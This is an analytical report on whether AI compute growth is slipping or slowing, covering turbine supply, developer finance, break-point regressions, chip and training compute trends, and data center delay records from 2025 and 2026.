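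Data centers can escape the ceiling for a while by taking a larger share of the turbines. In 2025, only about a third of GE Vernova's reserved slots were for data centers, and the head of its gas power business called data centers one of the smaller sources of demand. But even if their share of GE Vernova's output rose from a third in 2026 to all of it in 2030, their yearly supply of turbines would grow by only 46% a year. Counting gains in chip efficiency, the compute that these turbines could power would grow 1.9x a year, still below the 2.5x a year at which worldwide additions of AI chips have grown (author's arithmetic).

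So turbines can't support the current trend by themselves, even if no other buyers get any. Whether compute growth slows as a result depends on how much power data centers can get from the grid and other kinds of generators. Turbine orders also overstate future supply if customers reserve slots they later give up, and GE Vernova's reservations still outnumber its firm orders.

### When late compute delays the next order

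When a developer pays for new compute with revenue from its existing compute, a late delivery can also delay the money for the next batch.

Suppose that between one order and the next, each unit of compute earns v dollars. The developer can raise f dollars for every dollar it earns, and a new unit costs c dollars. Each round of earning and ordering then multiplies its compute by

M = 1 + f × v / c.

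If each round multiplies compute by M and takes p years, compute grows by a factor of M^(1/p) a year. One late delivery lengthens one round, which puts the developer behind by a fixed amount of time. Growth slows only if every round gets longer, or if the delay also reduces how much money the developer can earn or raise.

For example, if M is 4 and a round takes one year, an extra three months in every round reduces growth from 4x to 3.03x a year, as with the hardware generations above. If the shortage also drives away customers and makes lenders more cautious, so that the developer can buy a fifth less new compute per round, growth falls to 2.7x a year (author's arithmetic).

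OpenAI describes its business as such a loop. Its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its power capacity grew at almost the same rate. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, writes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If revenue follows compute, a six-month delay to everything would have left OpenAI with annualized revenue of about $11 billion at the end of 2025 (author's arithmetic, assuming smooth growth during the year). But the fact that revenue and capacity rose together doesn't show which one drives the other, and OpenAI was looking for investors to pay for more compute.

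There is more direct evidence that shortages lose customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Some business customers went to competitors because of the downtime, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

Yet other customers more than replaced the ones Anthropic lost. In the first quarter of 2026, just before those reports, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. Even if its compute was growing 4x a year, its revenue per unit of compute more than doubled over the quarter (author's arithmetic), so v in the formula rose during the shortage.

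Anthropic could then use the money to relieve its shortage. Its deal for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI caused much of the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026, and higher prices make it harder for smaller developers to grow.

### Revenue and borrowing in 2026

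For the largest developers, the finance loop was speeding up in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. The paper also reports signs that growth slowed during the year, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

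Developers can also borrow against future revenue, so a late delivery doesn't have to delay the next order. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and Google provides similar support for the data centers. The paper concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

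These contracts do expose someone to the cost of delay. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, rent on each building starts only when it is delivered, and the developer relies on that rent to repay its debt. Six months' interest on the full $3.2 billion at 7.75% is about $124 million, or 4% of the loan (author's arithmetic). A developer can probably absorb that once, but doing so on every project would be harder, and Epoch AI thinks the interest rate may already include some allowance for construction delays. Lenders also release the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they can see how deployment is going before most of the money is spent.

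The cloud companies are under more financial strain. According to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would depend more on savings and lenders. An article in The Information about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as the primary bottleneck. All three raise large sums to buy chips and rent them out, so their experience is better evidence about smaller cloud companies than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

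The risk of ordering too much compute may hold back growth more than a lack of willing lenders. A data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, so a developer must commit before it knows its future revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an extreme example in Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion. He told an interviewer quoted by The Decoder that demand arriving a year late would have the same effect. A cautious developer therefore orders less than its own forecast would justify. Longer lead times make forecasting errors more expensive, so they can slow growth even when lenders are willing.

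Over several years, growth in compute additions equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have increased capital spending by about 70% a year. With performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year, additions can grow about 2.5x a year. If spending grew by only 30% a year, additions would grow 1.9x, and if spending stayed flat, they would grow 1.5x (author's arithmetic).

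To make worldwide additions of compute grow 4x a year, companies would have to increase spending 2.7x a year. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world economy at its present size (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI considers such spending growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute growth at the leading developers will have to slow once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, even if every chip and building arrives on time.

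## Telling a slip from a slowdown in past data

Once compute has been below trend for a while, a forecaster can try to tell from the data whether its new path is parallel to the old one or flatter. The standard method is to fit a line whose height and slope can both change on a given date. With the scatter and number of observations a compute series might have, this method takes about three years to confirm a fall in growth from 4x to 3x a year, and longer under less favourable assumptions.

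### A line with a step and a change of slope

The economist Pierre Perron used this kind of line in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989), a study of US economic data. He allowed each series one break. He modelled the 1929 crash as a drop in level, and the slower growth after the 1973 oil shock as a fall in slope. In a compute trend, a one-time delay corresponds to the drop in level, and slower growth to the fall in slope.

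Applied to compute, the regression is

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b × t + θ × D(t) + γ × D(t) × (t − t₀) + scatter

Here t₀ is the date of the break, and D(t) is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The starting level is a, and b is the old growth rate in OOMs a year. The line jumps by θ at the break, and its slope changes by γ afterwards, so the new yearly multiple is 10^(b + γ). If γ is zero, compute runs −θ/b years behind its old trend after the break.

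| Path after the break | Step (θ) | Change of slope (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up, once complete | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month slip | −0.30 | 0 |
| Growth falls from 4x to 3x | 0 | −0.125 |
| Six-month halt, then growth of 3x | −0.30 | −0.125 |

*Coefficients on a 4x trend, in OOMs and OOMs a year. The break in the last row is the end of the halt. Author's arithmetic.*

A forecaster whose model leaves out the step, meaning the one-time drop in level, will mistake a slip for a slowdown. Suppose compute drops six months behind a trend of 4x a year and then grows at 4x a year again. If the fitted line can bend at the break but not drop, it has to rise less steeply afterward to fit the lower points. The estimated growth is 1.4x a year after one year of data, 2.4x after two and 2.8x after three (author's arithmetic, assuming the old line is known exactly).

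Leaving out the change of slope causes the opposite mistake. If growth falls from 4x to 3x a year, fitting a line that can only step down gives an estimated slip of about one month after one year of slower growth, four months after three years and six months after five (author's arithmetic). An estimated slip that keeps lengthening as data arrive is therefore a sign that growth has slowed.

### When every shock is permanent

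Perron's regression treats the break as the only lasting event, and every other departure from the line as scatter that soon disappears. A random walk with drift makes the opposite assumption. Compute grows each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year's growth starts from wherever it ended up:

log₁₀ C(t + 1) = log₁₀ C(t) + μ + ε(t + 1)

The drift, μ, is average growth (0.602 on a 4x trend), and ε is the shock. Nothing in the equation pulls compute back toward its old path, so shocks are permanent by default. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) applies a version of this model to the costs of 53 technologies and allows successive shocks to be correlated.

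The expected catch-up depends on the model. Suppose the trend is fourfold growth a year and compute is at half its trend today. If the shortfall is temporary scatter, compute should grow eightfold in a year and return to trend. Under a random walk, it should grow fourfold and remain at half of trend. If half of a typical shock, measured in OOMs, reverses within a year, compute should grow 5.7x and reach 71% of trend (author's arithmetic).

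Under a random walk, compute can still catch up with the old trend, because later shocks may be favourable. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs, compute now at half its trend level has a 7% chance of being on or above the old trend in one year and a 23% chance in four (author's arithmetic, assuming normally distributed shocks and a known drift). The chance rises because the range of likely outcomes widens over time, whereas around a fixed trend line it stays the same width.

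Compute data probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. Much of the scatter in training compute comes from differences between models and from errors in the estimates, which don't carry over to the next model, but a late chip factory can set back everything that follows. The two kinds of shock are hard to separate in a short series. Perron showed that standard tests can mistake a steady trend with a single break for a random walk. Once he allowed for the 1929 crash, he could reject the random walk for 11 of 14 series, but he had decades of data on each.

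### How long it takes to detect slower growth

Suppose a compute series has ten observations a year, and that they are scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs, or a factor of two. If σ is the scatter and N is the number of observations over T years, the standard error of the slope is about

σ × √12 / (T × √N).

This gives a standard error of 0.33 OOMs a year after one year, 0.12 after two and 0.06 after three. A fall in growth from 4x to 3x a year is 0.125 OOMs a year, so it takes about three years of data for the fall to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for calling a change significant. After only one year, an estimate of 3x would be compatible with true growth of about 0.7x to 14x a year (author's arithmetic).

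For n observations a year and a fall in growth of δ OOMs a year, the wait is

T = (48 × σ² / (n × δ²))^(1/3).

| Scatter | 4x to 3.5x | 4x to 3x | 4x to 2.5x | 4x to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 OOMs | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.2 OOMs | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.3 OOMs | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 OOMs | 7.1 years | 4.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
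| 0.7 OOMs | 8.9 years | 5.3 years | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |

*Years of data after the break until the fall in growth equals two standard errors. Author's arithmetic, assuming ten evenly spaced observations a year, independent errors, a known break date and a known earlier growth rate. The fit allows a step.*

Halving the scatter in the data shortens the wait to tell a slip from a slowdown by 37%, while doubling the number of observations shortens it by only 21%. A few precise measurements can therefore be more useful than many rough ones.

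The bottom row is realistic for training compute. In Epoch AI's analysis of frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, the prediction errors correspond to scatter of about 0.7 OOMs (author's arithmetic, assuming base-10 logarithms). In the same analysis, training compute for the wider group of notable models grew 4.4x a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. More than two years of data weren't enough to rule out growth having fallen by more than half or more than doubled.

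The three-year result also depends on several favourable assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Wait to detect a fall from 4x to 3x |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years |
| The forecaster knows that no step occurred | 1.9 years |
| The old growth rate comes from five years of similar data | 3.3 years |
| The forecaster wants an 80% chance of detection | 3.8 years |
| The threshold is three standard errors | 4.0 years |
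| Neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 4.4 years |
| Shocks are permanent, at 0.2 OOMs a year | 10 years |

*Author's arithmetic. Each row changes one assumption. Scatter is 0.3 OOMs except in the last row.*

The 80% row matters because a fall equal to two standard errors passes the test only about half the time. In the other cases, random error pushes the estimate below the threshold.

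Uncertainty in the old growth rate can limit this comparison. If the old rate comes from only three years of similar data, its standard error is slightly more than half the fall from 4x to 3x, so the fall never reaches two standard errors, however long the forecaster waits.

A stricter threshold makes sense when the forecaster picks the break date by looking for the biggest change in the data, because scatter alone will usually produce an apparent break somewhere. Taking the date from an outside event, such as the announcement of a delay or the start of a new chip generation, is safer. For example, Epoch AI puts the ramp of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2023 and the Blackwell ramp in early to mid-2025.

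If shocks are permanent, the standard error of the estimated drift is the standard deviation of the yearly shock divided by √T, where T is the number of years of data. Taking more observations per year doesn't reduce it.

A slip is easier to detect than a slowdown. With scatter of 0.3 OOMs, a six-month slip reaches two standard errors in about five months if the forecaster assumes that the growth rate hasn't changed, or in 1.6 years if the forecaster allows that it might have (author's arithmetic). So a forecaster will usually know that compute is below trend long before knowing whether the gap will widen.

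### The revised growth rate of chip additions

Epoch AI has already made one revision of this kind to its estimates of worldwide chip sales. It had earlier fitted a single line to quarterly additions since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026, it split the period and found growth of roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024.

The newer rate lies outside the earlier interval. That interval assumed constant growth, so it included uncertainty in the slope of a single line but not the possibility of a change in the growth rate.

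The quarterly table behind the earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on which quarters go into the fit.

| Quarters in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x |
| Q2 2022 to Q4 2025, with the last quarter incomplete | 3.4x |
| Q2 2022 to Q4 2023 | 4.4x |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025, Nvidia and Google only | 2.9x |

*Author's log-linear fits to Epoch AI's central estimates from January 2026, in H100-equivalents.*

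Data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete because Nvidia's and Broadcom's reports covered only its first month or so. Treating it as a full quarter cuts estimated growth from 3.9x to 3.4x a year, close to the published 3.3x, so the published figure may be too low. Late reporting looks just like a slowdown at the end of a series, so a forecaster should drop the last quarter until its data are complete.

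With a break at the start of 2024, the regression shows growth falling from 4.4x to 2.7x a year and an upward step of 26% (author's arithmetic). The step is misleading because the table begins to include AMD, Amazon and Huawei in that same quarter, which raises the additions it records. Epoch AI writes that these companies accounted for less than 10% of production at the time, but in its table they supply 25% of that quarter's H100-equivalents. With only Nvidia and Google, which the table covers from 2022, the step becomes a drop of about 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Growth still falls, from 4.4x to 2.9x a year (author's arithmetic).

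We still can't conclude that supply problems slowed growth in 2024, because the earlier rate of 4.4x averages a slow 2022 and a very fast 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and the H100 was new. Additions grew at an annualized rate of only about 1.6x between the second and fourth quarters of 2022 (author's arithmetic). The fast growth in 2023 may have been a one-time jump in the level of a series that otherwise grows about 2.5x a year. If so, 2023 put additions nearly a year ahead of their previous path (author's arithmetic, using Nvidia and Google only), and growth then returned to normal.

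An older estimate gives this reading some support. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. However, that figure covers the total stock of one company's chips, not worldwide additions, so comparing the two rates directly could show a break that isn't there.

### Chip generations and the latest quarters

The signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. A lull can strongly affect a trend fitted to a short period. Suppose additions grow steadily at 2.5x a year and then stay flat for one quarter. A line fitted to the latest four quarters gives growth of 1.9x a year, while one fitted to the latest ten gives 2.4x (author's arithmetic).

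Quarterly growth also varied widely in 2025, after the delayed Blackwell chips reached customers. Annualized, it was 4.2x in the first quarter, 1.6x in the second and 2.7x in the third (author's arithmetic). The second-quarter rate alone would have suggested a severe slowdown just before growth picked up.

New chip generations change prices as well as volumes. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year while buyers moved to Blackwell. If spending had grown by a steady 70% a year, annual growth in compute additions would have risen from 1.8x to 3.4x (author's arithmetic) with no change in the pace of spending or building. A fit should therefore cover at least one full generation, and preferably start and end at similar points in the cycle.

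How soon the data could confirm a further slowdown again depends on whether shocks last. From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, additions departed from a straight line with a standard deviation of about 0.03 OOMs. A fall in growth from 2.5x to 2x a year would reach two standard errors in about a year if those departures were temporary, and in almost three years if they were permanent (author's arithmetic). Both times are probably too short, because Epoch AI spreads each company's fiscal quarters evenly over months, which hides some of the variation.

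### Did training compute slow down around 2018?

A longer dispute concerns the largest training runs. In 2023, Lohn analysed Epoch AI's data and found that growth in frontier training compute had slowed after about 2017. In 2024, Epoch AI looked again with more models and found a similar slowdown, but didn't accept that growth was still slowing.

The two analyses define the frontier differently. According to Epoch AI, Lohn used models whose compute came within 10% of the previous record. Epoch AI used every model that ranked in the top ten when it was released, because one unusual record affects that group less.

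Epoch AI then fitted a single line, a line that bends, and a line that can both jump and change slope, as in Perron's regression. It compared the three fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. A difference of more than ten is usually considered very strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

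| Models | Single line | Change of slope | Step and change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all | 239.3 (5.3x) | 201.4 (3.3x) | 195.1 (4.4x) |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo models | 222.4 (5.3x) | 201.5 (4.2x) | 203.2 (4.8x) |
| Top ten language models | 151.2 (10.0x) | 136.3 (5.0x) | 135.7 (6.7x) |

*BIC scores from Epoch AI, with the latest yearly growth rate in brackets.*

A single line fits clearly worse in every row. Epoch AI also resampled the frontier data 1,000 times, and a broken line scored better than a single line every time. But a bend alone and a bend with a jump score almost the same. The difference is 1.7 without the AlphaGo models, and 0.6 in the other direction for language models. The data are good evidence that the trend changed, but they don't show clearly whether the level of compute changed as well as its growth rate.

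AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go, strongly affect the estimated trend because they used far more compute than other models of their time. Most of that compute went into simulating games. Including both models makes growth appear faster before their release and slower afterwards. Estimates of recent growth range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on whether the data include the AlphaGo models and on the type of trend fitted. After five years of growth at these two rates, the resulting compute levels would differ by a factor of about six (author's arithmetic).

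Epoch AI prefers the trend with a bend and without the AlphaGo models, in which compute grows 4.2x a year after 2018. The date of the bend is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they began to need large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If so, growth slowed because experiments had caught up with the available computers, not because of late deliveries.

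Lohn was right that the frontier grew more slowly after about 2017, and Epoch AI was also right that it kept growing at 4x to 5x a year after that. But a forecast that missed the slowdown would have been far too high. Training compute for frontier models released before June 2020 grew 6.9x a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives about 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP, over five times Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. Using the slower trend among all notable models in the same period, 3.2x a year, gives about a third of that estimate (author's arithmetic).

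Language models show a similar pattern. Compute growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds.

A better BIC score can also come from fitting noise. For Google DeepMind's top models, the line with a step had the best score, but it was worse than a single line at predicting models left out of the fit, so Epoch AI kept the single line. The estimate of the company's recent growth is 4.9x, 3.5x or 5.2x a year, depending on which of the three types of trend is used.

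Epoch AI also ruled out breaks that would leave fewer than ten models on either side. This prevents a few odd models from creating a break, but the method can't detect a slowdown that began with any of the nine newest models, which is the kind a forecaster would most like to know about.

### A record that rises in jumps

The record for the largest single data center is even easier to misread, because it stays flat between openings. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight campus to reach 2 million in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

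Suppose a forecaster notes the record at the end of every month and fits a line.

| Months in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| September 2024 to July 2026 | 3.7x |
| July 2026 to September 2027 | 1.0x |
| September 2024 to September 2027 | 2.5x |
| September 2024 to January 2028 | 2.6x |

*Author's fits to month-end records, using Epoch AI's estimates and its June 2026 schedule.*

A regression run in September 2027 with a break in July 2026 would estimate zero growth since the break, with a standard error of zero, because the record would have been the same for 15 months. Extending that line gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents for January 2028, 70% below the planned figure (author's arithmetic). The zero standard error is misleading because all 15 monthly readings measure the same data center. They provide only one observation of size, plus the fact that nothing bigger has opened since.

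Just before Goodnight's expansion, the record would be about 13 months behind Epoch AI's 3.3x trend. By January 2028, it would be less than four months behind (author's arithmetic). Every project in this example opens on schedule, so the lag and the catch-up both come from the spacing of the projects.

Comparing the peaks of successive jumps avoids most of this error. The comparison from Colossus 2 to Hyperion gives the 2.2x a year calculated earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well above the figure expected in June. Starting from that date and size also gives 2.2x (author's arithmetic). This is slower than the 3.3x trend, but it is still more than a doubling each year.

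Epoch AI expects its opening dates for record sites to be within three months of the true date 80% of the time, so a three-month slip at one site is no larger than an ordinary error in the data. An apparent acceleration may also come from such errors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading systems grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, while the largest data centers have grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. But Epoch AI's noise simulations for the newer series gave rates as low as 2.3x, so the underlying growth rate may not have changed.

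### When training runs stop getting longer

Growth in training compute can also slow when every chip and building arrives on time. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, and this may soon stop. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach a nine-month limit on their length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If total training compute grows 5x a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, everything else contributes a factor of about 3.6. Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless developers add chips faster. This is a fall of 0.146 OOMs a year, slightly more than a fall from 4x to 3x. With scatter of 0.3 OOMs and ten observations a year, detecting it would take about 2.7 years, which means early 2030 if the limit on run length arrives on the central date (author's arithmetic).

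The fall could be larger, because Epoch AI also says that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A 1.4x contribution to 5x annual growth is only about a fifth on a log scale. If a third is correct, growth would fall to 2.9x a year instead of 3.6x (author's arithmetic).

A forecaster who looked only at training compute could easily blame this on late data centers or longer lead times. The mistake is more likely because the limit may arrive during the flat stretch in the single-site record.

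Longer runs can also hide a real shortage for a while. Suppose late hardware reduces annual growth from everything other than run length from 3.6x to 3x. Developers could keep training compute growing at 5x a year by lengthening their runs 1.67x a year. A four-month run would reach nine months in about 1.6 years, and if runs stopped lengthening there, growth in training compute would drop from 5x to 3x at once (author's arithmetic). The regression would put the break more than a year and a half after the shortage began.

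To separate the two causes, a forecaster can divide each model's training compute by the length of its run, which gives the average rate of computation during training, and fit the same regression to that rate. The rate falls below its trend if chips are arriving late, but keeps growing at its old pace if runs have only stopped getting longer. The sample is smaller, however, because Epoch AI had training times for only 38 frontier language models released after 2020.

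## Reading supply records and revising the forecast

A line fitted to compute data takes about three years to confirm a fall in growth from 4x to 3x a year. Supply records can help sooner, because a data center that will open in 2028 usually has a site, contracts and permit applications well before then. But these records are harder to compare than compute figures, and much of the dispute over data center delays in 2025 and 2026 arose because analysts were counting different things.

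### What each record would show

Suppose compute is below a trend of 4x growth a year, and there are two possible explanations. In a slip, every delivery is six months late but compute still grows 4x a year. In a slowdown, growth has fallen to 3x a year.

| Record | After a slip | In a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Successive delays | Later projects are late by the same time | Later projects are later still |
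| Stored chips | The pile shrinks once buildings open | The pile keeps growing, or shrinks because buyers order fewer chips |
| Capacity under construction | Dips, then grows at its old pace | Grows more slowly for years, or rises only because projects take longer |
| Orders and spending plans | Spending moves to a later quarter, and plans for later years keep rising as before | Plans for later years rise more slowly |
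| Quoted lead times | Rise once, then hold steady | Keep getting longer |
| Causes of delay | Different problems at different sites | One worsening shortage or restriction affects most sites |

A forecaster learns little from the length of a single delay. If growth falls to 3x, capacity due after one year arrives only about three months late, which is less than the six-month delay from a one-time slip. The forecaster can recognize a slowdown if delays then lengthen by about three months with each year's projects.

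Suppose an analyst records 30 projects due each year, and individual delays have a standard deviation of six months. In a slowdown, the average delay rises by three months from one year's projects to the next. If delays are independent, the standard error of that increase is about 1.5 months, so two years of projects are just enough to detect it. But if a shared cause gives delays in the same year a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is four months and two years are far too few (author's arithmetic).

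The analyst would also have to wait for the late projects to open, because an average over finished projects leaves out the worst delays. Revised opening dates are available earlier. Epoch AI publishes construction timelines for 86 sites, which by September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### Delays that grow at a single site

The second phase of the Nebius campus in New Jersey fell further behind schedule than the first. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave, also had repeated delays, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It then aimed for 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, but satellite images from late October showed that several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, still had no chillers.

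Each developer's first announced delay was too short, but the causes were mostly local. Late deliveries from a few suppliers delayed the New Jersey site by two months, while Core Scientific struggled with permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 systems. These problems suggest a one-time delay rather than slower growth, because they give no reason to expect the next campus to be even later.

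The delay is longer at Project Jupiter, a large campus in New Mexico that Oracle is leasing for OpenAI's Stargate program. The public schedule had operations starting in the last quarter of 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In June 2026, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. By September the planned date was 2028, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power only in 2029. Some of these dates may refer to different stages of the project, but each is later than the one before.

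The site ran into problems with both its power plants and its gas supply. State officials found that one of two planned gas plants could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the threshold for stricter permits. In March the state refused to let a new gas pipeline cross its land. In April Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells, but these still needed the pipeline. A federal regulator began a full review in May.

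In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to seek relief from a contract when events are beyond its control. A source told Reuters that Oracle can't end the lease, and that the notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower rent. Oracle said that the project "remains on our planned schedule". This statement is hard to assess because the planned date had moved since the spring.

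A delay that grows in this way is evidence for a slowdown only if other sites face the same obstacles. Most sites don't need a new pipeline across state land, so Project Jupiter is weak evidence about growth in general.

### Oracle's sites for OpenAI

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed several data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*, Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed shortages of labor and materials and said the total size of the projects hadn't changed. A change from 2027 to 2028 could mean a delay of anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years.

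*Oracle Denies OpenAI Data Center Delays* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Oracle as saying there had been no delays to "any sites required to meet our contractual commitments". That statement could be true even if Oracle missed an internal target, as long as it met the date in its contract. Oracle dismissed later reports of trouble at its Abilene campus as "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Epoch AI's estimates give that denial some support, since they show Abilene growing steadily through the first half of 2026.

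If the Bloomberg report is right, it is evidence of a one-time delay rather than slower growth, because the same capacity still arrives, only later. A second postponement of the same sites would be better evidence of slower growth, especially if labor was again the cause.

### Counts of late projects

Sightline Climate found that 26% of 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late. Its count covers projects worldwide that are above 50 megawatts and have been announced since January 2024. Semafor reports that another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, so about 36% may have missed their original dates if the two groups don't overlap (author's arithmetic).

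This count can't distinguish a one-time delay from slower growth, because the published figures don't include the lengths of the delays or a comparable share for 2024. Latitude Media quotes Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the study, as expecting worse delays in 2026 because developers planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment. Worse delays would point to slower growth, but they are still a prediction. Wang also found that delays were most common among smaller and newer developers, and Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

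Sightline estimated that 30% to 50% of the at least 16 gigawatts scheduled for 2026 would be delayed past the end of the year, leaving 8 to 11 gigawatts. That is 1.3x to 1.9x the nearly 6 gigawatts added in 2025, or about 1.8x to 2.5x in compute if new chips do a third more work per watt (author's arithmetic). Worldwide compute additions have been growing 2.5x a year, so Sightline's range runs from a marked slowdown to none.

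Later articles repeated this estimate and sometimes changed it. TechSpot applied the 30% to 50% to American data centers and wrote that they would be "delayed or canceled", although Sightline's figure was global and covered only delays. In July 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported findings from a firm called Currence, but the figures of 777 sites, 16 gigawatts due and 5 gigawatts under construction matched those Sightline had published in February. Construction had surely progressed in those five months, so these were old figures and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

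SynMax's 40% estimate is narrower because it covers only delays of more than three months among American projects due in 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. In early April, workers had cleared six plots and begun building on one. SynMax thought one building might open in 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic.

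OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said their sites were on schedule. They and SynMax could both be right if the companies mean the first building and SynMax means the whole campus. SynMax's 40% figure fits a one-time delay and slower growth about equally well, since it covers only one year's projects. If SynMax repeated the survey for 2027 and found longer delays, that would favour slower growth.

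Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most of the capacity in Sightline's estimate was never likely to open in 2026. Many of the projects had no permits, financing or equipment orders, and SemiAnalysis lists such projects for 2028 or later in its forecast. They also think Sightline's figure of 5 gigawatts under construction is far too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for themselves.

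Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent. On a 2.5x-a-year trend, a 5% shortfall is a lag of about three weeks (author's arithmetic). These small revisions are evidence against a large slip in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slowdown, because we can infer little about growth over the following years from a forecast for one December, and outsiders can't check the data behind it.

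### Capacity under construction

The real estate firm CBRE publishes a longer record. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reported that capacity under construction in CBRE's main North American markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 6 at the end of 2025. When the figure came out, it was reasonable to read it as a sign of slower growth.

The supply data now look more like a temporary dip. GlobeSt (2025) gives CBRE's mid-2025 figure as 5.2 gigawatts, so construction had already partly recovered by the end of the year. It then rose 24.8% to a record 7.5 gigawatts in mid-2026, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). The report attributes the earlier weakness to power-related delays.

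This rebound favours a one-time delay over slower growth, with two reservations. The new record is only 18% above the 2024 peak after a year and a half, or about 12% a year (author's arithmetic). Capacity under construction also rises when projects take longer. If builders start the same capacity every year but need two years to finish it instead of one, the amount under construction doubles even though no more capacity opens each year. CBRE reports that power constraints are lengthening completion times.

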